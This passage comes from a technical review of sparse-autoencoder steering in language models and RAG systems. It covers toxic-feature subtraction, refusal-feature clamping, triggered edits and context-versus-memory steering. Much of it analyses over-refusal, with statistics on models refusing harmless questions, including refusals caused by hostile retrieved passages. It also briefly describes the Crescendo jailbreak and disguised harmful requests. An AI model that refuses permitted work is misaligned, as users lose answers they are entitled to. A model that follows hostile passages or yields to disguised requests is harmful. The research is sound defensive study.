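Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used public SAEs and looked for toxic features that these had already learned. They worked with GPT-2 Small and with Gemma-2-2B, a more recent model from Google, at two layers in each. They compared zeroing with three forms of subtraction:

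- constant subtraction, which removes a fixed multiple of the feature's direction from every token;
- per-input subtraction, which does the same, but only if at least one token in the input activates the feature;
- per-token subtraction, which changes only the tokens that activate it.

The models continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1. Zeroing lowered the average score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Preference training, which changes the model's weights, lowered it more than zeroing did in both models. Constant subtraction at the highest strength brought the average close to zero in GPT-2 and to 0.11 in Gemma, lower than all five of Goyal and colleagues' comparison methods. These are best-case results, because Goyal and colleagues tested the features one at a time and reported the one that worked best.

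Subtraction probably has a stronger effect than zeroing because it can push an activation past neutral and away from the concept. Zeroing could not do this in either the generator or the retriever.

With the stronger edit, GPT-4o-mini judged almost all of GPT-2's continuations incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, while Gemma stayed about as fluent as before at nearly every setting. Accuracy on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed for either model, even at a strength of 2.5, with the largest drop about 6 per cent. Goyal and colleagues conclude from this that the models kept their knowledge. GPT-2's results also show that such benchmarks can miss severe damage to a model's writing, so the stable scores in the SCAR experiment are only weak evidence that ordinary answers would remain usable.

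A larger SAE made suppression harder. When Goyal and colleagues switched from an SAE with 16,000 features to one with 65,000 in Gemma, toxicity after subtraction was 0.062 higher on average, because the larger SAE had split the concept into narrower features. Subtracting the sum of several toxic features reduced this gap to 0.01.

### Strengthening refusal features

O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then tried clamping each feature to 12, and feature 22373 raised refusals the most. The table shows its effect on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised as role play or hypothetical cases. It also shows accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).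 All figures are percentages.

| Feature value | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

The edit also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which another model steers a conversation towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Setting the feature to 12 cut the attack's average success rate from 55.9 to 32.6 per cent. But even a setting of 10 raised refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts by 35 percentage points, slightly more than it raised refusals of harmful ones.

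The lower benchmark scores are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. On MMLU, the edited model chose option C far too often. To check whether caution was the cause, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy fell again, in some cases by more, and the model generated the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from strengthening a feature at every token, whatever the feature represents. This is consistent with how clamping works, since it moves every token's representation a long way along one direction, but O'Brien and colleagues did not establish the mechanism.

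Clamping another feature, 20528, to 12 led the model to refuse 79.1 per cent of harmful WildGuard prompts and 19.5 per cent of harmless ones. GSM8K accuracy fell only to 76.9 per cent, but MMLU accuracy still dropped to 57.5 per cent.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) selects features from activations recorded during generation, because features that are active while a model reads a question may have little to do with what it writes. It marks each answer as a success or a failure and looks for features whose strength correlates with success. Starting at the last token of the prompt, it then adds each selected feature's direction to the activations, scaled by the feature's average strength in successful answers.

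Using one feature per layer in Gemma-2-2B raised refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 46.6 to 73.8 per cent on average over five runs. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which Cho and colleagues attribute to having only 108 samples.

They measured unwanted changes with a side-effect ratio:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{\text{number of answers that got worse}}{\text{number of answers that got better or worse}}$$

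On MMLU, the ratio was 0.21, compared with 0.41 for fine-tuning, which reached about the same accuracy. On HarmBench, it was 0.19. But the ratio is calculated separately for each benchmark, and because every HarmBench request is harmful, a model that refused everything would get a perfect ratio of zero there. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The ratio there was 0.51, meaning that about as many answers got worse as got better.

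Cho and colleagues describe over-refusal as low, but their own results at different strengths are less favourable. The table shows percentages from one run on Gemma-2-2B.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.4 | 52.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 9.5 | 52.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 21.9 | 52.0 |
| 1.5 | 60.4 | 36.7 | 51.4 |
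| 2.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 49.9 |

At normal strength, refusals rose by 14 points for harmful requests and by nearly 20 for harmless ones. At double strength, the model broke down and refused almost nothing. MMLU accuracy barely changed up to a strength of 1.0, so this edit damaged general ability much less than clamping one feature in Phi-3 Mini did.

Cho and colleagues also tried subtracting features that correlate with failure. With one such feature per layer, refusals on HarmBench rose only from 44.6 to 47.9 per cent, while adding success features raised them to 67.5 per cent. On one part of the bias benchmark BBQ, subtraction cut accuracy from 75.4 to 12.2 per cent. They conclude that steering should only amplify features that correlate with success. This goes too far for harmful content, because a feature that correlates with failure need not represent anything harmful. One of the BBQ features,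 for example, has a label about expressing choices and preferences. Cho and colleagues also subtracted a fixed amount from every generated token, which changes text that zeroing the feature would leave unchanged.

### Combining the two

Models can be less likely to refuse a harmful request when it is part of a plausible task. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of 900 such requests, each paired with a harmless one. In one pair, a film producer wants to pass illicit cash through a crowdfunding campaign, and the harmless version asks about ordinary marketing for such a campaign. Ding and colleagues argue that a push towards refusal may be too weak while the features that support the harmful answer are still active, so their method also suppresses those features.

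The method first lets the model begin its answer unedited. It then estimates how much each feature in each layer contributed to that beginning by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the beginning is to that feature. The model then starts again with the main contributors set to zero at every token of the answer. The features treated as harmful therefore differ from prompt to prompt.

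The refusal features stay the same for all prompts. Ding and colleagues chose them by comparing average strengths in three kinds of text:

$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^{\text{refusal}} - \max\big(\mu_j^{\text{neutral}},\; \mu_j^{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

A feature scores well if it is stronger in refusals than in both neutral answers and the model's unedited answers to harmful prompts. The method adds a fixed amount to the selected features, but only for the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal normally begins.

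They tested it on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open model without chat training, with an SAE at every layer. They also adapted the two refusal methods above to the same model. The table gives percentages. "Broken output" means degenerate text, and "collateral changes" are unintended changes to outputs outside the safety task.

| Edit | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | Broken output | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Collateral changes |
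| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal features, after O'Brien | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 | 6.2 |
| CorrSteer, one feature per layer | 43.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 46.3 | 16.6 |
| REINS, always on | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 26.4 |
| REINS, triggered | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 | 0.1 |

Some of the older methods' apparent safety came from broken output, but the comparison also puts them at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues took their feature from a refusal by Phi-3 Mini, which had extensive safety training. CorrSteer also needs successful refusals to learn from, and the model in this comparison refused only 3.7 per cent of the prompts.

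Ding and colleagues also tested each half of their method alone. Strengthening refusal produced more refusals but left many harmful answers. Zeroing the harmful features reduced harmful answers, but mostly replaced them with safe text rather than explicit refusals. That is a partial success when a chatbot receives a criminal request, but it could be the better outcome in the housing office if the safe text still answers the question.

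It is less clear what the zeroed features represent. For the crowdfunding request, these features included one for finding drugs and one for looking up private addresses. Ding and colleagues interpret them as generally supporting harmful answers, but the labels may describe the features poorly.

The 90.3 per cent in the top row is high partly because the team revised the prompts until this same model answered most of them. On three existing sets of harmful requests, the unedited model gave harmful answers about half the time, and the combined method again did best. The absolute numbers also depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini judged an average of 72.9 per cent of nine unedited models' answers to the disguised requests harmful, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged 46.3 per cent of the same answers harmful.

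### Always-on and triggered edits

Always-on edits change every answer, although most users ask nothing harmful. A trigger applies the edit only when some detector fires. Let $G$ be the gain on harmful prompts from an always-on edit and $C$ its cost on harmless ones. If the detector fires on a share $t$ of harmful prompts and a share $f$ of harmless ones, then roughly

$$G_{\text{triggered}} \approx t\,G, \qquad C_{\text{triggered}} \approx f\,C$$

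This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to how strongly the edit affects the output for a given prompt. A good detector has a high $t$ and a low $f$, so it removes most of the edit's unwanted effects while keeping most of its benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a triggered version of their edit, with feature 22373 set to 12. A separate 7-billion-parameter model switched the edit on only for prompts it classified as unsafe. Compared with applying the edit to every prompt, this reduced refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts from 68.4 to 9.1 per cent, close to the 6.0 per cent without any edit. MMLU scores recovered from 36.0 to 66.2 per cent and GSM8K scores from 35.6 to 84.7 per cent. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 96.0 to 85.9 per cent because the detector missed some. The triggered version kept 73 per cent of the edit's gain in refusals of harmful prompts and 5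 per cent of its added refusals of harmless ones.

Suppose the housing office receives 1,000 questions, ten of them harmful, and these rates apply. With the always-on edit, the generator would refuse about four more of the harmful questions and 617 more of the harmless ones. With the triggered edit, the increases would be about three harmful questions and 30 harmless ones. WildGuard's harmless prompts are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones, so the office should see fewer harmless questions refused than these figures suggest. The detector makes far more difference to these users than the choice between clamping to 10 or 12.

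Ding and colleagues built their trigger from the SAE. The trigger averages each feature's strength over the prompt's tokens and compares the result with a stored pattern, the difference between average harmful and average harmless prompts. The edit switches on if the cosine between the two exceeds a threshold. Adding the trigger kept almost all of the gain and cut collateral changes from 26.4 to 0.1 per cent (last two rows of their table). On the harmless twins, always-on editing increased over-refusal, while the triggered version stayed close to the unedited model.

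With a detector this good, there is a serious objection to an edit that aims at refusal, because the system could simply refuse every prompt the detector flags. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, a fixed refusal for every flagged prompt would have blocked at least as many harmful prompts as the edit did, without needing an SAE. It would also have refused some harmless prompts that the edited model answered, but the detector flagged few harmless prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the edit where the detector is uncertain, which seems more useful. The case is stronger for an edit that weakens toxic features, because its purpose is to let the model answer.

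A feature can also act as its own trigger, as in per-token subtraction, which edits only the tokens where the feature is active. In GPT-2 this reduced toxicity less than per-input subtraction, by 0.05 to 0.12, but at layer 20 of Gemma it was the best of the conditional edits. The weaker GPT-2 result may be due to timing, since an edit at one token can affect only what comes after it. If the feature becomes active on an insult, subtracting it there is too late to prevent that insult.

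Multiplying a feature's existing strength has no effect when the feature is inactive, because its strength stays at zero. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their refusal feature was slightly active even in ordinary benchmark questions, and multiplying it by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8 per cent.

### When the harmful text is in a retrieved passage

Retrieval makes the prompt much longer, which is a problem for any trigger that reads it. A question may have 15 tokens, and eight passages of 100 words add roughly 1,040 more. Suppose that a toxic feature crosses its threshold by mistake on one token in a thousand. A per-input trigger fires if this happens anywhere, and for $n$ independent tokens the probability is

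$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

The chance that the trigger fires is 1.5 per cent for the question alone and 65 per cent with the passages. Real activations cluster, so the second figure is probably too high, but the trigger would still fire much more often with the passages than without them. If one of the eight passages is hostile, the trigger should fire every time, even if the question is innocent.

Ding and colleagues' trigger uses an average over the prompt. With the passages included, the question supplies only 1.4 per cent of the tokens, so the average would mostly reflect the documents. A harmful question paired with harmless encyclopedia articles might therefore not activate the trigger, and An and colleagues found that such combinations produced most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. An operator could run the trigger on the question alone, but it would then miss a hostile post in the passages.

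The detector also needs to distinguish reading a hostile passage from endorsing it. A feature that responds to a slur may be active in an insult, in a news report that quotes the insult, and in an article that condemns it. The SCAR experiment labeled whole texts, which provides little training signal about who is speaking. In one of its examples, the model continued a news story about the American government. Without the edit, the model invented a quotation in which the Iranian president called Americans stupid. With the edit, the president said that the White House would have made a big mistake. This is an improvement in an invented story, but if a retrieved article contained the original quotation, the same change would misreport a source.

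Goyal and colleagues came closest to testing this distinction. They asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful, while applying per-token subtraction. The model still answered sensibly, and the main difference was that it censored or altered some words. They call this the ideal outcome. It may be for a general chatbot, but a user who wants to know exactly what a councillor said at a meeting needs the actual words. They also checked the answers by hand, and for only a few questions.

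The choice of which tokens to edit also matters. Constant subtraction acts on the prompt as well, so it would change how the generator reads the passages. Weakening hostility there might make the post less likely to affect the answer, but might also make the model less able to recognise the post as hostile and leave it out. CorrSteer and REINS edit only from the end of the prompt onwards, which leaves the passages as they are. The generator can still draw on them, because attention at every layer copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. If an edit at a single layer removed the concept from the current token, a later layer could bring it back from the passage. REINS can zero features in many layers, which should make it harder for the concept to return.

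REINS chooses which features to zero based on what the generator has begun to write, so a hostile passage that the generator is not using should have little influence on the choice. But the beginning of an answer may itself quote hostile text, and the method would then weaken the features needed to report it accurately. A fair test would give a generator the same hostile post with three different questions: one that invites it to agree with the post, one that asks what the post claims, and one to which the post is irrelevant. The test would count hostile statements, misquotations and refusals separately.

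## Changing how the generator uses retrieved passages

A generator with passages in its prompt can answer from them, answer from what it learned in training, or decline to answer. Several studies since 2024 have edited activations to shift this choice and, unlike the studies of toxicity and refusal features above, tested the edits with documents in the prompt. Most of these edits change how much a passage affects the answer, whatever the passage is about. Most of the tests used false or irrelevant passages rather than hostile ones.

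### Context and memory

Suppose the generator learned in training that the city's housing register closes in March, but a retrieved notice gives June. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict: the context (the text in the prompt) and the memory (what the model's weights store) support different answers. Here the notice is probably right, since it is newer. If the June date came from a careless forum post instead, memory might be the better source. Models sometimes answer from memory even when prompted to use the passage.

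Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) introduced SpARE in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. It was an early method for using SAE features to control whether a model relies on the text in its prompt or the knowledge stored in its weights. They found that activations in the middle layers signal when the two conflict, so an operator can detect a conflict while the model is running.

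SpARE looks at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. It compares cases where the model went on to answer from the passage with cases where it answered from memory, and scores each feature by its mutual information with the outcome:

$$I(Z_i; Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y} P(z, y)\,\log\frac{P(z, y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

$Z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $Y$ records which source the model used. The score is zero if the feature's strength gives no information about the source. If the feature is either on or off and each source accounts for half the answers, the highest possible score is 1 bit. In that case, a feature that is on in 90 per cent of answers from one source and 10 per cent of answers from the other scores 0.53 bits.

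The method ranks the features in a layer by this score and keeps the top features that together account for a chosen share of the layer's total score. It then edits the activation by removing features linked to the unwanted source and adding features linked to the wanted one.

### One feature at a time

In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) steered a language model with single features. They took questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and paired each with either the passage that answers it or an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to answer from the passage, or to write "Unknown" if it had no relevant information.

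They counted an answer as memory-based if the model gave it both with and without the passage and the passage did not contain it. They counted an answer as context-based if it changed when the model received the passage and the passage contained the new answer in full. They call the answer "Unknown" a refusal, but "declining" is clearer because the answer has nothing to do with safety.

From 500 examples of each kind, they computed a score for every feature in the public Llama Scope SAEs:

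$$s_j = r_j^{\text{context}} - r_j^{\text{memory}}$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of examples in which feature $j$ is active at the last token of the prompt. Only about 0.06 per cent of features were active at least 20 percentage points more often before context-based answers than before memory-based ones, and about 0.02 per cent showed a difference that large in the other direction. A second score made the same comparison between declining to answer and answering.

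Xin and colleagues then tried to change the model's behaviour on 300 questions by adding the direction of one high-scoring feature at a time, at a strength chosen for that feature on separate examples. The best features switched the model from answering from memory to using the passage nearly 100 per cent of the time, and did as well at turning "Unknown" into an answer. Switching the model from the passage back to memory worked less often. Random features did worse in every case. This comparison is useful because the paper's formula adds the direction to the SAE's reconstruction, so every edit, including the random ones, also loses the reconstruction residual.

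A success rate near 100 per cent doesn't mean the answers were right, because a steered answer counted as context-based if it shared enough words with the passage. One of the study's examples asks which company used Saint Helena as an important port. The passage is about the island's flax industry and its dependence on aid from the British government. The unedited model ignores the passage and correctly answers "East India Company". The edit changes the answer to "British government", which the study counts as a success.

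The features still worked on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The features for declining and answering also worked with up to five documents in the prompt, with an average success rate that stayed at about 80 per cent or higher. Xin and colleagues did not run this test for the choice between context and memory.

Changing the prompt caused more trouble. When "NULL" replaced "Unknown" as the requested response, features from layer 19 or earlier often still made the model decline, but the success rate of features from later layers dropped to about zero. For example, when asked what IRC stands for, the model wrote "NULL" with a feature from layer 15 and "Unknown" with one from layer 29. The later feature apparently represented the word "Unknown" rather than the decision to decline. Testing with a single prompt would not have revealed this difference, and an operator who rewords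 the system prompt could unknowingly disable an edit that uses a later-layer feature.

Xin and colleagues also examined four attention heads that copy text from the context into the answer. Features that favour the passage made these heads attend more to the passage and less to the word "Unknown" in the instructions. Features for declining to answer had the opposite effect, and random features had little effect. So the edit seems to work by changing what the model reads from the prompt.

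### Fewer features along a path

SpARE can need more than 50 features in a single layer, and it usually edits several layers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that some of these features have a larger effect alone than the whole group together. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the most effective feature ranked fairly low by mutual information. Their explanation is that an effective feature may depend on an earlier one, which also activates other features that have little effect. SpARE includes these other features because they also correlate with the outcome, and this dilutes the edit.

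Key Path Identification (KPI) tries to keep only the features that matter:

1. In each of a range of layers, take the ten features with the highest mutual information among those that are stronger when the model follows the passage.
2. Strengthen each feature alone and record which five features rise most in its own layer and in each later one.
3. Draw an arrow from the strengthened feature to each feature that rose, and rank features by how many arrows reach them.
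4. Test the top-ranked features one by one on 200 questions. The layer with the most effective feature becomes the key layer.
5. Strengthen the selected features in the key layer and the layers before it, at the last token of the prompt.

Ten example questions are enough for step 2, because adding more hardly changes the pattern of arrows. On one dataset, the procedure left eight features for Gemma-2-9B.

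Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on NQ-Swap and Macnoise, two datasets whose makers replaced the right answer in each question's passage with a different one. For each model and dataset, they used 200 questions on which the model had ignored the altered passage and given the original answer. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the replacement answer.

The table shows the success rate in per cent. SpARE's results come from Zhang and colleagues' own runs. The last two columns are a check for side effects, and give the percentage of questions that the edited model still answered correctly when the passage and the model's memory agree.

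| Model and dataset | No edit | SpARE | KPI | SpARE, no conflict | KPI, no conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.3 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 0.7 | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | 2.3 | 55.7 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Macnoise | 2.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
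| Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise | 2.5 | 43.0 | 75.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18 per cent over SpARE, with the success rate rising about 10 percentage points, from 56.7 to 66.8 per cent. More than half of that gain came from Gemma on Macnoise, where they think SpARE edited the wrong layers. The gain in the other five comparisons averaged 5.6 points. Both methods did far better than a prompt with three worked examples of following a conflicting passage, which succeeded 14 per cent of the time.

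KPI's smaller side effects are a stronger argument for it. Without an edit, the models answered 99.6 per cent of the no-conflict questions correctly. SpARE lowered this to 84.9 per cent on average and KPI to 96.6. In an ordinary RAG system, most passages probably don't contradict what the model learned in training, so an always-on edit that makes one in seven of those answers wrong would do more harm than good.

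KPI's settings also carried over better than SpARE's to FaithEval, a harder test in which whole passages are written to support a false answer, instead of having one name swapped. KPI raised the models' success rates on FaithEval by 6 to 13 percentage points. SpARE's settings lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 48.0 per cent to 13.1 per cent or less, depending on which dataset the settings came from.

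Both methods depend on editing only the last token of the prompt. Edits there changed accuracy on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice questions, by less than one percentage point. When Zhang and colleagues edited every token instead, accuracy with SpARE fell to between 23 and 30 per cent, about the level of guessing, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses. Accuracy with KPI stayed at 60 per cent or above.

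It is less certain that the arrows explain KPI's advantage. Step 4 measures each candidate's effect directly on 200 questions, and SpARE has no such step. A method that skipped the arrows and kept the features with the largest individual effects might do nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues do show that the selected features work better together than any one does alone.

With one feature, Xin and colleagues made almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's answers match the passage, while KPI reached only 50.7 and 58.5 per cent with ten. The difference probably comes mostly from the tests. KPI's test required one particular altered answer, while Xin and colleagues accepted any answer that shared enough words with the passage. They also report the best feature at each layer, at a strength tuned for that feature.

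### Recovering from misleading passages

The tests so far usually put a single passage in the prompt. Real prompts often contain the right passage alongside distractors, which are misleading passages on the same topic. Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanics of Interference*, studied questions that a model gets wrong because of distractors. Their method, Lat-Defuse, recovered the right answer for up to 94 per cent of these questions with Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models. The questions came from BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions (web searches) and PopQA (facts about people, works and places).

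Lat-Defuse uses counterfactual optimisation, which searches for a small change to the model's features that would have led to the right answer. It leaves the model and the SAE unchanged and finds the first token at which the wrong answer differs from the right one. An optimiser then adjusts the feature strengths, under constraints that limit the change, until the model produces the right token at that point.

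This procedure requires the right answer in advance. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make this point and conclude that the method shows a capacity for repair, not automatic correction. The target token also differs between questions, which implies a separate optimisation for each one. Lat-Defuse therefore couldn't run in a deployed system in its present form, and an operator who already had the right token wouldn't need the method.

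The 94 per cent figure also applies to a narrow group of questions. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the test used about 255 examples per model, all chosen because distractors had misled the model, and each prompt placed the right passage between two difficult distractors. The figure can't be compared with the accuracy of a system that has to find its own errors among all the questions it receives.

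The result may still be useful for research. Giannetti and colleagues argue that because changing a few features is enough, the interference from distractors is localised in the model and can be repaired systematically. If so, researchers could look for a general fix among the features that many of the individual repairs share. But an optimiser that can adjust features freely might be able to produce almost any token. If it could just as easily steer the model to a wrong answer that appears in none of the passages, we would learn little about distractors from its success. Labelling the changed features afterwards wouldn't resolve this because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, such labels do not uniquely identify the mechanism the model normally uses.

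A deployed version would have to detect that an answer is wrong, identify the correct passage, and apply an edit learned in advance. Each step can fail, and if the system chose the wrong passage, the edit would push the model towards the distractor.

### Refusals caused by retrieved text

A hostile or dangerous passage can also make the generator refuse a harmless question. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RAGRefuse, a test set for this kind of over-refusal. Each item pairs a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages, and the number and order of harmful passages vary. In one item, the user asks about the clinical steps for evaluating chest pain. Two passages give ordinary medical advice, and the third offers a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

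The set has 2,970 items, 495 of them reserved for testing. They cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law and finance, plus a mixed category. The harmful texts come from existing safety datasets, and a language model wrote the harmless questions and passages. A second model classified each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect one.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 53.4 per cent of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 per cent. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, but its refusal rate rose steeply with the number of harmful ones. Placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled the rate. Llama refused most often on chemistry, followed by medicine and law. If the housing assistant behaved like this, one hostile post among the retrieved passages could leave the family without an answer.

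Some of these refusals may be correct. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and in some items every passage is harmful, so the passages may not contain what the user asked for. The judge's category of indirect refusals includes replies that the question cannot be answered, so an accurate reply that the passages don't help could count as a refusal. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found many such replies when they gave models irrelevant documents.

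To reduce over-refusal, Maskey and colleagues use a steering vector without an SAE. Their method, SafeRAG-Steering, records the activations at one layer while the model generates an answer, scales each to length 1, and averages them over the tokens to get one vector $h$ per answer. The steering vector $v$ is the mean of $h$ over a group $A$ minus its mean over a group $R$.

Group $A$ contains harmless questions that the model answered when given harmless passages. Group $R$ contains harmless questions that the model refused when given at least one harmful passage. At run time, the method adds $\alpha v$ to the activation of every token the model generates.

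Over-refusal fell from 53.4 to 4.3 per cent in Llama and from 4.7 per cent to zero in Qwen. The test set has 263 harmless questions, so Llama's refusals fell from about 140 to about 11.

Maskey and colleagues chose the layer and $\alpha$ by trying combinations on a slice of the test set and keeping the one that gave the most direct answers. This probably makes the final figures look somewhat better than they would on new questions. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 49 points, but a separate validation set, drawn from the 2,475 items in the training split, would have removed the doubt.

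A more serious problem is that the paper gives no refusal rate after steering for the 232 harmful questions in its test set. The abstract states that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but the reported results cover only harmless questions. A model that answered everything would have an over-refusal rate of zero, the best possible score. The search for settings did nothing to prevent this, since it rewarded only direct answers to harmless questions. Maskey and colleagues also collected a group of harmful questions, but they did not use it to compute $v$.

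Groups $A$ and $R$, which were used to build $v$, differ both in whether the model answered and in whether the prompt contained a harmful passage. The direction may therefore combine "answer instead of refusing" with "treat these passages as harmless". The second part could make the model more willing to use a dangerous passage. Comparing answered and refused questions that all had harmful passages would separate the two.

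The over-refusal rate also doesn't measure what the answers contain. The judge counts any attempt to answer as a direct answer, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. If the steered housing assistant told the family to avoid the districts where a certain ethnic group lives, that answer would lower the rate.

### When relying on passages helps

An edit that makes the generator follow its documents more closely also makes it repeat more of their faults. Consider only the questions on which passage and memory disagree. Let $p$ be the share where the passage is right, $m$ the share where memory is right, and $c$ the share where the generator follows the passage. If the generator's choice doesn't depend on which source is right, its accuracy on these questions is

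$$A = c\,p + (1 - c)\,m$$

Raising $c$ by $\Delta$ changes accuracy by $\Delta\,(p - m)$, so it helps only if the passages are right more often than the model's memory. If an edit raises $c$ from 0.3 to 0.8, accuracy rises by 42.5 points when the passages come from the housing office's rulebook ($p = 0.9$, $m = 0.05$) and falls by 15 points when they come from the residents' forum ($p = 0.3$, $m = 0.6$).

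The tests of KPI are an extreme case, because every altered passage is false and the unedited models gave the original answer to almost every question. An edit that raises the "success rate" from almost zero to 67 per cent therefore makes two-thirds of the answers wrong. Altering passages is a reasonable way to imitate documents newer than the model, and Zhang and colleagues state that they assume the retrieved evidence should be followed. A safety filter cannot assume this, because its purpose is to handle cases where some of the evidence should not be followed.

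For harmful content, whether the generator should rely more or less on the passages depends on where the harm comes from. Relying on them more would probably make things worse when a document contains dangerous instructions, but it might help when the generator adds harmful material of its own to a harmless text. For bias, an edit that favours the passages would presumably increase the slope $s$ in Kim and colleagues' equation, while one that favours memory would leave more of the generator's own bias. None of the studies in this section measured these effects.

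Detecting conflicts would only partly help. The signal that Zhao and colleagues found could limit the edit to questions where the passage and the model's memory disagree, which would avoid most of the damage in the no-conflict columns. But the signal doesn't show which source is right. When a passage is prejudiced, there may also be no conflict to detect, because the model may have learned the same stereotype that the forum post repeats.

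Declining to answer is safer when neither source is reliable, and Xin and colleagues' features for declining could in principle be used to make the model do so. But people with ordinary questions would then get no answer, which is the problem SafeRAG-Steering tries to solve.

The operator often knows where a passage came from, even when the generator's activations may not reveal it. The housing office can label each passage as rulebook or forum when it builds the index. It could then strengthen the generator's reliance on context when all the passages are from the rulebook and weaken it when they are all from the forum. Mixed prompts are harder because an edit at the last token changes how the model uses all eight passages at once, so weakening the influence of one hostile post would also weaken that of the traffic report beside it. To treat them differently, the operator would have to edit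 only the hostile post's tokens, which these studies did not try, or remove the post from the prompt.

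## Which kinds of content can be detected and suppressed

How hard unwanted content is to detect depends on what makes it unwanted. A detector can identify a passage's topic from its words, but it cannot tell from them whether a claim is true or whether the other retrieved results balance the passage. The table lists six kinds of unwanted content and what a feature or direction would have to represent to detect each one.

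| Content | What a feature or direction would have to represent | What experiments have shown | Stage tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topics and named entities | What a passage is about | Zeroing one feature changed the results of four selected queries; C²U slightly reduced unwanted results | Retriever |
| Tone and toxicity | How the writer treats the subject | Subtracting toxic features made continuations less toxic | Generator, no retrieval |
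| Hazardous knowledge | Details that help someone cause harm, as opposed to the science around them | Clamping brought accuracy on dangerous biology questions close to guessing | Generator, no retrieval |
| Social and political bias | An unfair link between a group and a trait | Large effects in simple tests, small ones with clinical notes | Generator, no retrieval; image search |
| Private information | A fact about a person who has not agreed to its release | C²U slightly reduced retrieval of sensitive topics in fictional biographies | Retriever |
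| False claims | Whether a statement matches the facts | Steering reduced agreement with true statements as well as false ones | Generator, no retrieval |

Topics are the easiest kind of content to represent with a single direction each, because a retriever already arranges texts by subject. Private information is hard to represent this way. A feature could respond to phone numbers, but the housing office's number and a tenant's number look the same. The operator needs to know whose number it is, and that information is more likely to be in a database than in the passage's vector.

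### Three hard distinctions

Passage filters and edits to toxic features in the generator both have to distinguish text that mentions toxic language from text that endorses it. For example, a history of racism may quote the same slur that a forum post uses against a neighbour.

Some evidence suggests that features can represent what a text does as well as what it is about. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared searches using SAE features with those using ordinary embeddings. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the embeddings returned a text about such loops, while the features returned a text that kept repeating the same few French words. A slur is a harder case because a history book and a forum post can both contain it, and only the surrounding sentences show who is insulting whom.

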